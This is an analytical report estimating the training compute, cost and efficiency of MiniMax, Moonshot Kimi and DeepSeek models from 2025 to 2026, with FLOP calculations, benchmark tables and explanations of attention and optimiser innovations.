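Outsiders had to guess how much compute reinforcement learning took for R1 and Qwen3. The Shanghai company MiniMax disclosed the amount for its own reasoning model, MiniMax-M1, when it released the model in June 2025. It reported in *MiniMax-M1* (2025) that the full reinforcement learning run used 512 H800 chips for three weeks, at a rental cost of $534,700. That is very little money for a model that MiniMax ranked alongside R1 and Qwen3-235B-A22B, but it covers only the last stage of training.

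### From rental price to FLOP

Three weeks is 504 hours, so 512 chips provide about 258,000 chip-hours. The price works out at $2.07 per chip-hour, within the range of $1.50 to $3.00 that two Epoch AI researchers assume for this period: Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*. With the H800's peak speed, the chip-hours give an upper limit:

258,000 × 3,600 seconds × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 9.2 × 10²³ FLOP

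The real figure must be far lower, because a chip generating text spends much of its time waiting for the model's weights to arrive from memory. At Epoch AI's utilisation range of 5–20%, the run took between 4.6 × 10²² and 1.8 × 10²³ FLOP. This range may be too narrow, since Denain and Wu use 1–10% in the appendix to the same article. That would put the run between 9 × 10²¹ and 9 × 10²² FLOP.

Counting operations would be more exact, but MiniMax did not say how many tokens the model generated. At 8 FLOP per active parameter per token, the figure used for R1, the 5–20% range corresponds to 125–500 billion tokens. MiniMax trained on roughly 160,000 problems, and by the end of training the model's answers on mathematics and programming tests averaged over 20,000 tokens. At that length, the model would have made about 40 to 160 attempts per problem, which is plausible. Epoch AI estimated that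 R1's first round used about 2 trillion tokens, so M1's run was probably several times smaller.

### What the price leaves out

MiniMax built M1 on MiniMax-Text-01, a mixture-of-experts model from January 2025 with 456 billion parameters, 45.9 billion of them active. According to *MiniMax-01* (2025), the report on that model, pre-training went through 7.2 trillion, 3.2 trillion and 1 trillion tokens in turn, followed by 358 billion tokens that taught the model to handle longer texts. To prepare it for reinforcement learning, MiniMax then trained it on another 7.5 trillion tokens, 70% of them science, code, books and reasoning. The 6ND rule gives:

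MiniMax-Text-01: 6 × 45.9 billion × 11.8 trillion ≈ 3.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Continued pre-training: 6 × 45.9 billion × 7.5 trillion ≈ 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP

| Stage of M1's training | Basis of the estimate | FLOP | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training of MiniMax-Text-01 | 11.8 trillion tokens | 3.2 × 10²⁴ | 59–61% |
| Continued pre-training | 7.5 trillion tokens | 2.1 × 10²⁴ | 38–39% |
| Reinforcement learning | 258,000 chip-hours at 5–20% utilisation | 0.05–0.18 × 10²⁴ | 1–3% |

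The headline figure therefore covers 1–3% of roughly 5.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training compute. Reinforcement learning's share would be small at any utilisation, because it would have made up only 15% of the total even if the chips had run at peak speed for all three weeks.

Reinforcement learning accounts for a somewhat larger share of the cost than of the compute because its chip utilisation was low. At $2.07 per chip-hour and Epoch AI's 15–35% utilisation for pre-training, the two earlier stages would have cost $9 million to $21 million, so the $534,700 for reinforcement learning is about 3–6% of the total. It is less than 0.5% of the $141 million that MiniMax spent on research compute in a year, according to its stock-market prospectus.

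The price also excludes supervised fine-tuning and the work needed to make the run succeed. In early experiments, for example, the software that generated answers and the software that trained on them assigned different probabilities to the same tokens, and the model stopped improving. MiniMax traced the fault to the network's output layer and fixed it by storing that layer's numbers in 32 bits.

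Much of M1's ability also came from the stages before reinforcement learning. MiniMax's chart of the $534,700 run shows accuracy on AIME 2024 rising from 68% to 80%, so the model could already solve most of these problems when the run began.

### Lightning attention

MiniMax attributed the low price to two innovations. One is lightning attention, which needs less computation than ordinary attention to use the text before each token. In ordinary attention, the network computes a query, a key and a value for each token, each of which is a list of d numbers. It multiplies each token's query by the key of every earlier token to score how relevant the earlier token is. A function called softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, which the network uses to average the values. For a text of n tokens, the computation grows with n² × d, so doubling the length of the text quadruples the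 computation.

Linear attention leaves out softmax, which allows the network to do the multiplications in a different order. With Q, K and V for the tables of all queries, keys and values, and Kᵀ for K with its rows and columns swapped:

(Q × Kᵀ) × V = Q × (Kᵀ × V)

The left side requires a score for every pair of tokens. On the right side, the network first combines the keys and values into a single d × d table. Each new token adds its key and value to this table and reads from it with its query, so the work per token stays constant as the text grows, and the total work grows with n × d².

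Updating the table one token at a time is slow on chips designed to do many calculations at once. Lightning attention therefore divides the text into blocks of 256 tokens. Within a block, the network compares tokens directly, in parallel, and it uses the table only for earlier blocks.

A table of fixed size cannot hold every detail of a long text. In MiniMax's experiments, models with only lightning attention were poor at finding a specific fact in a long document. MiniMax therefore kept ordinary attention in every eighth layer, or 10 of the 80. This cuts the computation that grows with n² to an eighth of what it would be if every layer used ordinary attention.

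The amount of compute this saves depends on the length of the text. MiniMax did most of Text-01's pre-training on sequences of 8,192 tokens. The formulas in *MiniMax-01*, which are for a simpler network without experts, imply that a model of this width would save about 15% of its compute at that length. Long answers save much more. MiniMax calculated that M1 needs less than half of R1's FLOP to generate 64,000 tokens and about a quarter to generate 100,000. The released M1 writes at most 80,000 tokens, so the often-quoted figure of a quarter applies to answers longer than it can produce. For very short answers, M1 probably needs more compute than R1 because it has 24% more active parameters.

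Lightning attention thus mainly reduces the cost of running the model. It also makes reinforcement learning cheaper, because that stage consists largely of generating long answers.

### CISPO

The other innovation, CISPO, is a reinforcement learning algorithm. Generating answers takes a lot of compute, so MiniMax used each batch for 16 successive updates. After the first update, the model differs slightly from the one that wrote the answers. CISPO corrects for this by weighting each token by a ratio r, its probability under the current model divided by its probability under the model that wrote it.

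Very large ratios can destabilise training. GRPO, a widely used algorithm from DeepSeek researchers, deals with this by ignoring a token in a good answer once r exceeds a limit. Suppose the limit is 1.2 and the first update raises a token's probability from 1% to 3%. Then r is 3, and the token has no influence on the remaining updates. MiniMax found that this happened most to words such as "However", "Wait" and "Recheck". They are rare at first, so their ratios change quickly, but they mark the points where a model reconsiders its reasoning. CISPO caps the ratio instead of dropping the token, so the token in the example would keep contributing, with a weight of 1.2.

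MiniMax tested CISPO on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B with a set of mathematics problems. CISPO reached the same AIME 2024 score as DAPO, an improved version of GRPO, in half as many updates. If each update takes the same compute, CISPO halves the compute needed for reinforcement learning, at least for that model and kind of problem. The saving is small for M1, because doubling the length of its reinforcement learning would have added only 1–3% to its total training compute.

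### Whether M1 beat its compute or only its price

M1 was about as capable as R1 and the Qwen3 flagship. MiniMax released two versions, which can write up to 40,000 and 80,000 tokens. The 80,000-token version beat R1 on eight of the 14 benchmarks for which MiniMax gave both scores, and the Qwen3 flagship on 12 of 16. The 40,000-token version makes a fairer comparison because R1 and Qwen3 were limited to 32,000 tokens in these tests. It beat R1 on the same eight benchmarks, but Qwen3 on only eight of 16.

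| Benchmark | M1, 80,000 tokens | M1, 40,000 tokens | R1 | Qwen3 flagship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 76.9 | 74.6 | 70.0 | 81.5 |
| GPQA (science questions) | 70.0 | 69.2 | 71.5 | 71.1 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 56.0 | 55.6 | 49.2 | 34.4 |
| OpenAI-MRCR, 128,000 tokens (finding details in long texts) | 73.4 | 76.1 | 35.8 | 27.7 |
| SimpleQA (factual knowledge) | 18.5 | 17.9 | 30.1 | 11.0 |

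M1 used about 5.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training compute, compared with 4 × 10²⁴ for R1 and 4.8 × 10²⁴ for the Qwen3 flagship. It came out five months after R1 and seven weeks after Qwen3. If the models were equally capable, M1's efficiency margin is 0.5 over R1 and 0.8 over Qwen3 assuming efficiency improves 3× a year, or 0.3 and 0.7 assuming 10×. M1's strength with long texts might justify somewhat higher margins, but DeepSeek had updated R1 in May 2025, and the updated model beat M1 on 13 of 16 benchmarks.

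M1's price was therefore lower than its rivals' only because it left out nearly all of the model's training. The base model, MiniMax-Text-01, has a better claim to efficiency. It took roughly a tenth of the compute of Llama 3.1 405B and scored higher on seven of the 12 benchmarks in MiniMax's main comparison. DeepSeek had shown almost the same saving three weeks earlier with V3, which used about as much compute as Text-01 and scored higher on nine of the 12.

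### M2 and later models

MiniMax released M2 in October 2025 without a technical report or any description of its training data, as the newsletter article *Open-Weights Coding Leader* noted. Seven months later, *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) reported that MiniMax had trained M2 on 29.2 trillion tokens. M2 has 9.8 billion active parameters, about a fifth of M1's. Its pre-training therefore took 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a third of M1's total.

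M2 nevertheless ranked first among open-weight models, including M1, on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. Even if M2 had only matched M1, its margin over M1 would be 2.1 at 3× a year and 1.4 at 10×. These figures leave out M2's post-training, which MiniMax credits with most of the model's practical ability. They also leave out any benefit from Claude's outputs, which Anthropic says MiniMax trained on. M2's post-training would have to use more compute than its pre-training to bring the margin at 3× down to 1.

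MiniMax went back to ordinary attention in every layer of M2, so the saving did not come from lightning attention. The hybrid design had seemed as good as ordinary attention in the tests for Text-01, but at larger scale it was clearly worse at reasoning that combines several facts. The company also tried restricting attention in some of M2's layers to nearby tokens. This hardly changed the score on MMLU (85.6 against 85.5), but it lowered the score on one test with 128,000-token texts from 90 to 72. A design that needs less compute can thus appear to lose no capability on the standard benchmarks that analysts use to calculate efficiency margins.

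Dividing the experts into smaller pieces did help. MiniMax compared two small models with the same number of active parameters and training tokens, one using 2 of 32 experts for each token and the other 8 of 128. The model with 128 experts scored 24.1 on a set of mathematics problems, compared with 19.6 for the other, but only 0.4 points higher on MMLU.

With M3, released in June 2026, MiniMax returned to attention that needs less compute, in another form. M3 first selects the blocks of earlier text that seem relevant and compares tokens only with those. MiniMax reported that, at a length of a million tokens, this cuts the compute per token to a twentieth of the previous generation's. SemiAnalysis' *minimax m3* describes a test on a 109-billion-parameter model in which attention took 28.4 times less compute per token, but the model generated text only 7.6 times faster. MiniMax also promoted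 its October 2026 model, M3.1 Flash, on running cost. *MiniMax launches M3.1 Flash model, says it cuts AI agent costs* (Riley, 2026) reports a reduction of 70%.

MiniMax released M4, its newest flagship, on 3 December 2026, and still used CISPO to train it. Instead of giving a price for the reinforcement learning, MiniMax said it used the equivalent of 20% of pre-training compute. For M1, the ratio was 1–3% in FLOP, or about 3–6% in chip-hours, so reinforcement learning has grown much faster than pre-training.

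M4 has 66 billion active parameters, so each trillion tokens of pre-training takes 4.0 × 10²³ FLOP. If MiniMax used as many tokens as for M2, pre-training took 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP and reinforcement learning took another 2.3 × 10²⁴, nearly half of M1's total compute. An outsider who applied the 6ND rule only to M4's pre-training would miss a sixth of the compute in these two stages.

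## Did Kimi K2 and its successors stay cheap as they improved?

Moonshot AI is a Beijing start-up with backing from Alibaba and the internet company Tencent. It released Kimi K2 in July 2025, a month after MiniMax-M1. K2 is a mixture-of-experts model with 1.04 trillion parameters, 32.6 billion of them active. Moonshot reported in *Kimi K2* (2025) that it pre-trained the model on 15.5 trillion tokens, so the 6ND rule gives:

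6 × 32.6 billion × 15.5 trillion ≈ 3.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Kimi K2 took 8% less training compute than DeepSeek-V3. It has about 50% more parameters than V3, but slightly fewer are active for each token. Moonshot also borrowed much of V3's design, including its form of attention. The two models are therefore unusually well suited to a comparison at roughly equal compute.

### K2 against DeepSeek-V3

Moonshot compared K2 with the Qwen3 flagship and the March 2025 version of V3, which DeepSeek had improved through further post-training. It switched off Qwen3's thinking because K2 does not reason at length before it answers.

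| | Kimi K2 | DeepSeek-V3, March 2025 | Qwen3 flagship, thinking off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training compute (FLOP) | 3.0 × 10²⁴ | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 4.8 × 10²⁴ |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 65.8 | 38.8 | 34.4 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual (the same, in more programming languages) | 47.3 | 25.8 | 20.9 |
| Tau2-bench (serving customers with software tools) | 66.1 | 48.8 | 37.3 |
| ACEBench (calling tools) | 76.5 | 72.7 | 70.5 |
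| LiveCodeBench v6 (programming) | 53.7 | 46.9 | 37.0 |
| OJBench (contest programming) | 27.1 | 24.0 | 11.3 |
| GPQA (science questions) | 75.1 | 68.4 | 62.9 |
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 49.5 | 46.7 | 24.7 |

K2 beat V3 on all eight benchmarks, so it was clearly more capable for the same pre-training compute. But some improvement was expected anyway, because K2 came out six and a half months after V3. If methods become three times as efficient each year, they should have become 1.8 times as efficient in that time.

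The gains are also uneven. K2 led V3 by 27 points at fixing software but by only 3 in mathematics. A general improvement in pre-training would probably have raised scores more evenly, so much of the lead in software and tool use must come from post-training aimed at those tasks.

Moonshot put a lot of work into that stage, none of which is counted in the 3.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP figure. It collected more than 3,000 real software tools, generated over 20,000 artificial ones, and gave models tasks that required them. One model played the user, a simulator returned the tools' results, and a third model discarded failed attempts. For programming tasks, Moonshot ran real code in more than 10,000 isolated environments at once.

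K2 loses its lead over Qwen3 in mathematics when Qwen3's thinking mode is on. In MiniMax's comparison, Qwen3 with thinking on scored 81.5 on AIME 2025, while K2 scored 49.5. R1 also beat K2 on that test, with 70.0, but K2 scored higher than R1 on science questions and much higher on fixing software. With slightly less training compute, K2 was therefore the strongest of these models on some tasks but not all.

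On 17 July 2025, after about 3,000 votes, K2 ranked first among open models and fifth overall on the LMSYS Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers.

### Muon and its stability fix

Moonshot's main aim in pre-training was for the model to learn more from each token. One of its methods was to replace the usual optimiser, AdamW, with Muon. An optimiser sets how far to change each parameter after each batch of text, using a gradient that shows how a small change to each parameter would affect the error. AdamW scales the change separately for each parameter, while Muon works on a whole table of parameters at once. Muon keeps a running total of recent gradients and rescales it so that the update has about the same strength in every direction, which prevents a few directions with large gradients from dominating.

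In earlier experiments with its Moonlight model, Moonshot found that Muon substantially outperformed AdamW at the same model size and compute. But Muon made large runs less stable, because the relevance scores in attention, called logits, could grow very large. When Moonshot trained a test model with 9 billion active parameters using plain Muon, the largest logits passed 1,000. Logits that large can make the error jump suddenly and sometimes cause the whole run to fail.

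Moonshot's fix, QK-Clip, sets a limit of 100. If the largest logit in an attention head is S and S exceeds 100, QK-Clip multiplies the weights that produce the queries and those that produce the keys by:

√(100 ÷ S)

If S is 400, both sets of weights shrink by half, so their product shrinks to a quarter and the logit returns to 100. QK-Clip changes only the heads that exceed the limit. MuonClip is Moonshot's name for the combination of Muon and QK-Clip.

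During K2's training, the largest logits stayed at the limit for about the first 30% of the run, then fell below it. The error never jumped in 15.5 trillion tokens. A bad jump can raise the cost of training as well as harm the model's quality, because the developer may have to go back to an earlier copy of the model and repeat part of the run.

### Rephrased text and more experts

Good training text is scarce, and a model that reads the same passage many times starts to memorise its wording. Moonshot therefore had a language model rewrite passages in different styles. It split long documents into pieces, rewrote them in order and checked that the new version kept the meaning. It then tested the method on an early copy of K2 with SimpleQA, a test of factual knowledge:

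| Training text | Passes through it | SimpleQA score |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | 23.8 |
| One rewritten version | 10 | 27.4 |
| Ten rewritten versions | 1 | 28.9 |

All three options take about the same training compute if the rewritten text is as long as the original, so the five-point gain is another equal-compute result. Moonshot used the method more cautiously in K2 itself, rewriting each collection of text at most twice. It also turned mathematical documents into study notes. K2's compute total leaves out the compute used for rewriting.

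Moonshot measured the benefit of more experts in a form that is easier to compare with an efficiency margin. It defines sparsity as the total number of experts divided by the number active for each token. V3 uses 8 of 256, a sparsity of 32, and K2 uses 8 of 384, a sparsity of 48. In small experiments with the number of active parameters held constant, Moonshot calculated how much compute a sparsity of 48 saved in reaching the same prediction error:

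| Compared with a sparsity of | Compute saving |
|---|---|
| 8 | 1.69× |
| 16 | 1.39× |
| 32 (as in V3) | 1.15× |

The benefit shrinks as sparsity rises. Extra experts gave K2 only a 1.15-fold compute saving over V3, while keeping up with the 3× trend required a 1.8-fold saving. Muon, better text and post-training would together have to provide the remaining factor of 1.6. The experiments used about 10²⁰ to 10²¹ FLOP, thousands of times less than K2, so the saving at full size could differ.

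Moonshot gave up a little training efficiency so that K2 would need less compute to run. K2 uses 64 attention heads per layer, half as many as DeepSeek-V3. Doubling the number would have lowered the prediction error by 0.5–1.2%, but it would have raised the compute needed to run the model on a 128,000-token text by 83%.

### Where the $4.6 million came from

In November 2025 Moonshot released K2 Thinking, a version of K2 that reasons at length. It scored 93% on the telecoms part of Tau2-bench, the highest result Artificial Analysis had measured. CNBC, as quoted on Simon Willison's blog, reported that the model cost $4.6 million to train, citing a source familiar with the matter. The low reported cost helped start what The Star's *Why new model of China's Moonshot AI stirs 'DeepSeek moment' debate* (2025) described as a new argument over America's lead in AI.

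Moonshot's chief executive, Yang Zhilin, said in a question-and-answer session on Reddit that the reported USD4.6 million cost of training Kimi K2 "is not an official number" (Lv, 2025, *Moonshot AI’s CEO Says Reported USD4.6 Million Cost of Training Kimi K2*). He added that the cost was hard to quantify because research and experiments made up a major part of it.

It was also unclear which training the figure covered. CNBC gave it as the cost of K2 Thinking, but The Decoder's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K2 Thinking sets new agentic reasoning records* gave it as the cost of training K2. K2 Thinking is K2 with more post-training, so the figure could cover the original pre-training, the additional post-training, or both.

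The 6ND figure can be used to check the first possibility. Moonshot trained K2 on H800 chips, like DeepSeek. At $2 per chip-hour, the rental price DeepSeek assumed for V3, $4.6 million buys 2.3 million chip-hours:

2.3 million × 3,600 seconds × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 8.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP at full speed

K2's pre-training took 3.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so the chips would have had to run at 37% utilisation, which is within the usual 30–50%. The required utilisation would be 28% at $1.50 per chip-hour and 56% at $3.00.

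The $4.6 million figure is therefore believable as the price of K2's pre-training, though slightly low. To finish the job for that amount, Moonshot's chips would have had to be busier than DeepSeek's, which reached 35% utilization on V3 by the same measure. DeepSeek also did much of V3's arithmetic in the faster FP8 format. Moonshot stored some numbers in FP8 but did not calculate with them, because its early tests suggested that doing so might harm the model.

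If the reported sum instead paid only for turning K2 into K2 Thinking, it bought about nine times as many chip-hours as MiniMax used for M1's reinforcement learning. At the 5–20% utilisation typical of reinforcement learning, those chip-hours would provide 0.4 × 10²⁴ to 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 14–54% of K2's pre-training compute. K2 Thinking's total would then be 3.4 × 10²⁴ to 4.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. This is still close to the totals for R1 and the Qwen3 flagship, but the finished model would have cost about twice the reported sum.

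*Kimi K2 Thinking Outperforms Proprietary Models with New Techniques*, a newsletter article, pointed out that $4.6 million was $1 million less than DeepSeek's figure for V3. The comparison is valid only if the $4.6 million covered K2's pre-training. The article also describes two features that affect the cost of using the model. Moonshot fine-tuned K2 Thinking to work with 4-bit numbers, which roughly doubled its output speed. Moonshot also offered a "heavy" mode that runs eight lines of reasoning at once and combines them, using eight times the usual computation.

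### From K2.5 to K3

Moonshot made K2.5 by continuing K2's pre-training on about 15 trillion tokens of mixed text and images, according to *Kimi K2.5* (2026). With the same 32.6 billion active parameters, this adds 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and brings the total to 6.0 × 10²⁴, twice K2's. An estimate that applied the 6ND rule only to those 15 trillion tokens would miss half of the compute. If K2.5's successor, K2.6, reused its pre-training, K2.6's total was also about 6.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP, plus any further post-training.

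Kimi K3, which Moonshot announced on 16 July 2026, is much larger than K2. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, of which 104 billion are active for each token, according to the technical report, *Kimi K3* (2026). That is 3.2 times as many active parameters as in K2. The active share also rose slightly, from 3.1% to 3.7%.

The launch post, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026), does not give the number of training tokens. Nor does a detailed account of the 47-page technical report by genaiassembling, in *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*. Each trillion tokens takes 6.2 × 10²³ FLOP, so the total depends on what one assumes:

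| Assumed training tokens | K3's pre-training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of K2 | Multiple of K2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15.5 trillion, as for K2 | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| 30.5 trillion, as for K2 and K2.5 together | 1.9 × 10²⁵ | 6.3 | 3.2 |
| 36 trillion, as for Qwen3 | 2.2 × 10²⁵ | 7.4 | 3.8 |

K3 passed the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP if Moonshot trained it on more than 16 trillion tokens. If K2's pre-training cost $4.6 million and K3's cost the same per operation, K3's would have cost between $15 million and $34 million. This estimate is rough because Moonshot may have used different chips.

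These totals exclude post-training, which was probably substantial. Moonshot trained nine teacher models, each for one of three subject areas and one of three levels of reasoning effort, and then distilled them into one model. According to genaiassembling, Moonshot created 51.2 million isolated environments for training and testing.

### How close K3 came to the frontier

K3 scored 57 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index at launch and ranked third, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. By the start of August it was fourth. codepointer, in *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, gives these scores under version 4.1 of the index:

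| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 59.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 58.9 |
| Kimi K3 | 57.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 55.7 |
| GLM-5.2, the next open-weight model | 51.1 |

K3 also came first on WebDev Arena, where people judge web pages that models have built. In Moonshot's own tests, it beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of 35 benchmarks, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12, according to a count in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). Moonshot acknowledged that K3 was weaker overall than Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and less pleasant to use.

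scaling01 objected to the choice of benchmarks. Of the 35, 24 tested vision or the use of tools, while none tested long texts or advanced mathematics. Epoch AI's early results support the objection. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, K3 did worse than GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months older.

The choice of scale therefore makes a difference. The blogger scaling01 first converted K3's Artificial Analysis score to the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and got 158.3. scaling01 then calculated the ECI directly from K3's benchmark scores, using both Epoch AI's and Moonshot's results, and got only 155.5, with a 90% range of 153.9 to 158.2. Fable 5 scored 160. K3 was near the frontier in programming and office work, but further behind in general.

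Kimi K3 was not cheap to use. Moonshot charged $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, and *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) contrasts this with R1, which DeepSeek sold at a steep discount to its rivals. K3 could still cost less than a rival on particular tasks. On Moonshot's internal programming benchmark, it scored four points below Fable 5 at 38% of the cost, according to genaiassembling.

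### Efficiency or scale

Moonshot says K3's "scaling efficiency" is about 2.5 times K2's. *Kimi K3 Reveals How a Giant Frontier AI Model Works* explains the term as how much the model improves for a given amount of training compute. Moonshot attributes the gain to three changes to the network and to better training methods and data.

The first change is Kimi Delta Attention, which replaces full attention in 69 of K3's 93 layers. Like MiniMax's lightning attention, it stores earlier text in a fixed-size table. A simple version only adds to the table, so entries with similar keys blur together. Kimi Delta Attention first fades each row at its own rate, then removes what the table already holds for the new token's key, and then writes the new value. The other 24 layers keep full attention for the same reason as in MiniMax's design.

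Attention Residuals change how information passes between layers. Normally each layer adds its output to a running sum, and by the ninetieth layer the contribution of the first is hard to pick out. K3 divides its layers into blocks, and each layer weights the output of each earlier block separately. *Kimi K3, The Manos, The Mythos, The Legendos* (Chen, Choudhari and colleagues, 2026) puts the gain in compute efficiency at 1.25×. It also reports that the method adds about 4% to training overhead when the layers are spread over many chips, so most of the gain should carry over to chip time.

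K3 also has more experts per layer, 896, and uses 16 of them for each token. Using twice as many experts per token as K2 would normally double the data chips send each other, but Moonshot avoided this by halving the size of what it sends to each expert. Sparsity, the ratio of total experts to those used, rises only from 48 to 56. In K2's experiments, the larger step from 32 to 48 cut compute by a factor of just 1.15. If the separate gains multiply, the changes other than Attention Residuals must together supply a factor of 2 for the total to reach 2.5.

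K3 came out a year after K2, so a 2.5-fold gain is slightly below what a trend of 3× a year would predict and far below what 10× would. If K3 was trained on as many tokens as K2, it used 3.2 times K2's compute. The 3× trend would then predict a model as good as K2's methods could produce with almost ten times K2's compute, whereas Moonshot's figure implies eight times. On this evidence, K3 did not beat its compute-based estimate. The finished model may have improved by more than Moonshot's figure implies, since that figure seems to describe pre-training and would then miss any progress in post-training.

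Scale probably contributed more than efficiency to K3's improvement over K2. The two would have contributed equally if K3 had used 2.5 times K2's compute, or about 12 trillion training tokens. That is less text than Moonshot used for K2, and Moonshot is unlikely to have used less for a model three times the size. It is less certain that scale contributed more to the improvement over K2.5. Assuming K2.5 was as efficient as K2, scale contributed more only if K3 was trained on more than 24 trillion tokens.

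Moonshot's explanation also emphasises scale. According to genaiassembling's summary of the technical report, Moonshot argues that open-model developers had progressed rapidly in reinforcement learning and longer reasoning, but had mostly kept their models at around a trillion parameters. It expected the gap to the best closed models to widen unless open-model developers also scaled up pre-training. K3 does more than twice as much arithmetic per token as DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which has 49 billion active parameters.

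K3's efficiency by American standards is harder to judge, because Anthropic and OpenAI do not publish the compute of the models it competed with. scaling01 estimates that Opus 4.8 has roughly 1.5 trillion parameters and GPT-5.6 closer to 3 trillion, based partly on a remark by the head of the coding company Cursor. If those guesses are right, K3 was almost twice as large as Opus 4.8, which it beat, and about the same size as GPT-5.6 Sol, which it came close to matching.

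## Did DeepSeek repeat its result with V3.1, V3.2 and V4?

DeepSeek built V3.1 (August 2025) and V3.2 (December 2025) on the network it had pre-trained for V3 in 2024, so most of their compute came from training V3. DeepSeek did not release a newly pre-trained model until V4, in April 2026. V4 is the first real test of whether DeepSeek could again exceed the capabilities estimated from its compute.

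### V3.1 and V3.2

DeepSeek made V3.1 by training V3 further on texts of up to 128,000 tokens, keeping its design and 37 billion active parameters. V3.2 started from the last version of V3.1 and changed one part of the network, replacing ordinary attention with DeepSeek Sparse Attention (*DeepSeek-V3.2*, 2025).

In sparse attention, a small component called the lightning indexer first scores how relevant each earlier token is to the current one. The network then applies full attention only to the 2,048 highest-scoring tokens. At the end of a 128,000-token text, that is about a sixty-fourth of the comparisons ordinary attention would make. The indexer still scores every earlier token, so the work per token grows with the length of the text, but each score takes little arithmetic.

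DeepSeek adapted the existing network to work this way in two steps. It first trained the indexer alone on 2.1 billion tokens, so that its scores matched the weights that full attention produced. It then trained the whole model on 943.7 billion tokens with sparse attention switched on. By the 6ND rule, the second step took 2.1 × 10²³ FLOP, about 6% of V3's pre-training. Epoch AI estimates the total for V3.2-Exp, the experimental version, at 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. V3's pre-training and the sparse step make up 3.5 × 10²⁴ of that, which leaves the rest for V3.1's additional training and for post-training.

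V3.2-Exp was about as capable as V3.1. It scored similarly on standard benchmarks and in user votes, and four points higher on an outside test of reasoning over long texts. So sparse attention raised training compute slightly without clearly improving capability. It did make the model cheaper to run, and DeepSeek cut its prices for outside developers by more than 50% (DeepSeek, 2026).

The final V3.2 also differs from V3.1 in its post-training budget, which was more than 10% of the pre-training cost. This difference matters more for compute-based estimates. If the pre-training cost means V3's 2.664 million chip-hours, post-training took at least 266,000, compared with 5,000 for V3 and slightly less than 266,000 for the reinforcement learning of MiniMax's M1. Post-training's share of FLOP was probably below 10%, because reinforcement learning typically runs at 5–20% utilisation. At that rate,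 266,000 chip-hours provide 0.05 × 10²⁴ to 0.19 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 1–6% of V3's pre-training compute.

DeepSeek reported that V3.2 performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking on several reasoning benchmarks. OpenAI has not published GPT-5's compute, so only the comparison with K2 Thinking yields a margin. K2 Thinking came out a month earlier and took an estimated 3.4 × 10²⁴ to 4.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, so V3.2's margin over it is close to 1. A variant called V3.2-Speciale did better than GPT-5, but DeepSeek achieved this partly by penalising long answers less during training, so some of its advantage comes from computation while answering.

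When DeepSeek presented V3.2, it wrote that the gap between closed and open models seemed to be widening, and blamed this partly on open developers using too little compute for post-training. It did not present V3.2 as proof that less compute was enough.

### How much compute V4 took

V4 comes in two sizes, both mixtures of experts. DeepSeek stated in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) that V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, 49 billion of them active, and that V4-Flash has 284 billion, 13 billion of them active. It trained them on 33 trillion and 32 trillion tokens:

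V4-Pro: 6 × 49 billion × 33 trillion ≈ 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP

V4-Flash: 6 × 13 billion × 32 trillion ≈ 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP

V4-Pro used three times as much compute as V3, and V4-Flash used a quarter less than V3. The 6ND estimate for V4-Pro is 3% below the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. That estimate excludes post-training and attention, which added about 13% for V3, so V4-Pro's full total is probably above the threshold.

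Unlike V3's, these figures cannot be checked against hardware. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* gave the type and number of chips and the chip-hours for each stage. The cost came to about $5.5 million, a figure repeated in surveys such as *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025). The V4 report's sections on infrastructure, pre-training and post-training give no chip-hours or cost and do not identify the training chips. DeepSeek reports there that it tested one piece of software on both Nvidia and Huawei chips, but this doesn't show which it used to train V4. DeepSeek's separate technical documentation for V4 (2026) covers the model's design, size, licence and types of data but not its training compute, cost or hardware.

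If V4-Pro had run on V3's hardware with the same efficiency, pre-training would have taken about 7.9 million chip-hours and cost $16 million at $2 per chip-hour. V4-Flash would have taken 2 million chip-hours and cost $4 million. The actual figures could be quite different, since DeepSeek changed both the network and the training software.

### V4-Flash against V3.2

DeepSeek compared the pre-trained versions of V3.2 and both V4 models on the same 24 benchmarks. V4-Flash beat V3.2 on 17 of them with about two thirds of the compute (2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP against 3.8 × 10²⁴). It did better on nearly all the knowledge tests but worse on some tests of mathematics and programming:

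| | V3.2 | V4-Flash | V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute (FLOP) | 3.8 × 10²⁴ | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 9.7 × 10²⁴ |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 65.5 | 68.3 | 73.5 |
| FACTS Parametric (factual recall) | 27.1 | 33.9 | 62.6 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 62.8 | 69.5 | 76.8 |
| BigCodeBench (programming) | 63.9 | 56.8 | 59.2 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 60.5 | 57.4 | 64.5 |
| LongBench-V2 (long texts) | 40.2 | 44.7 | 51.5 |
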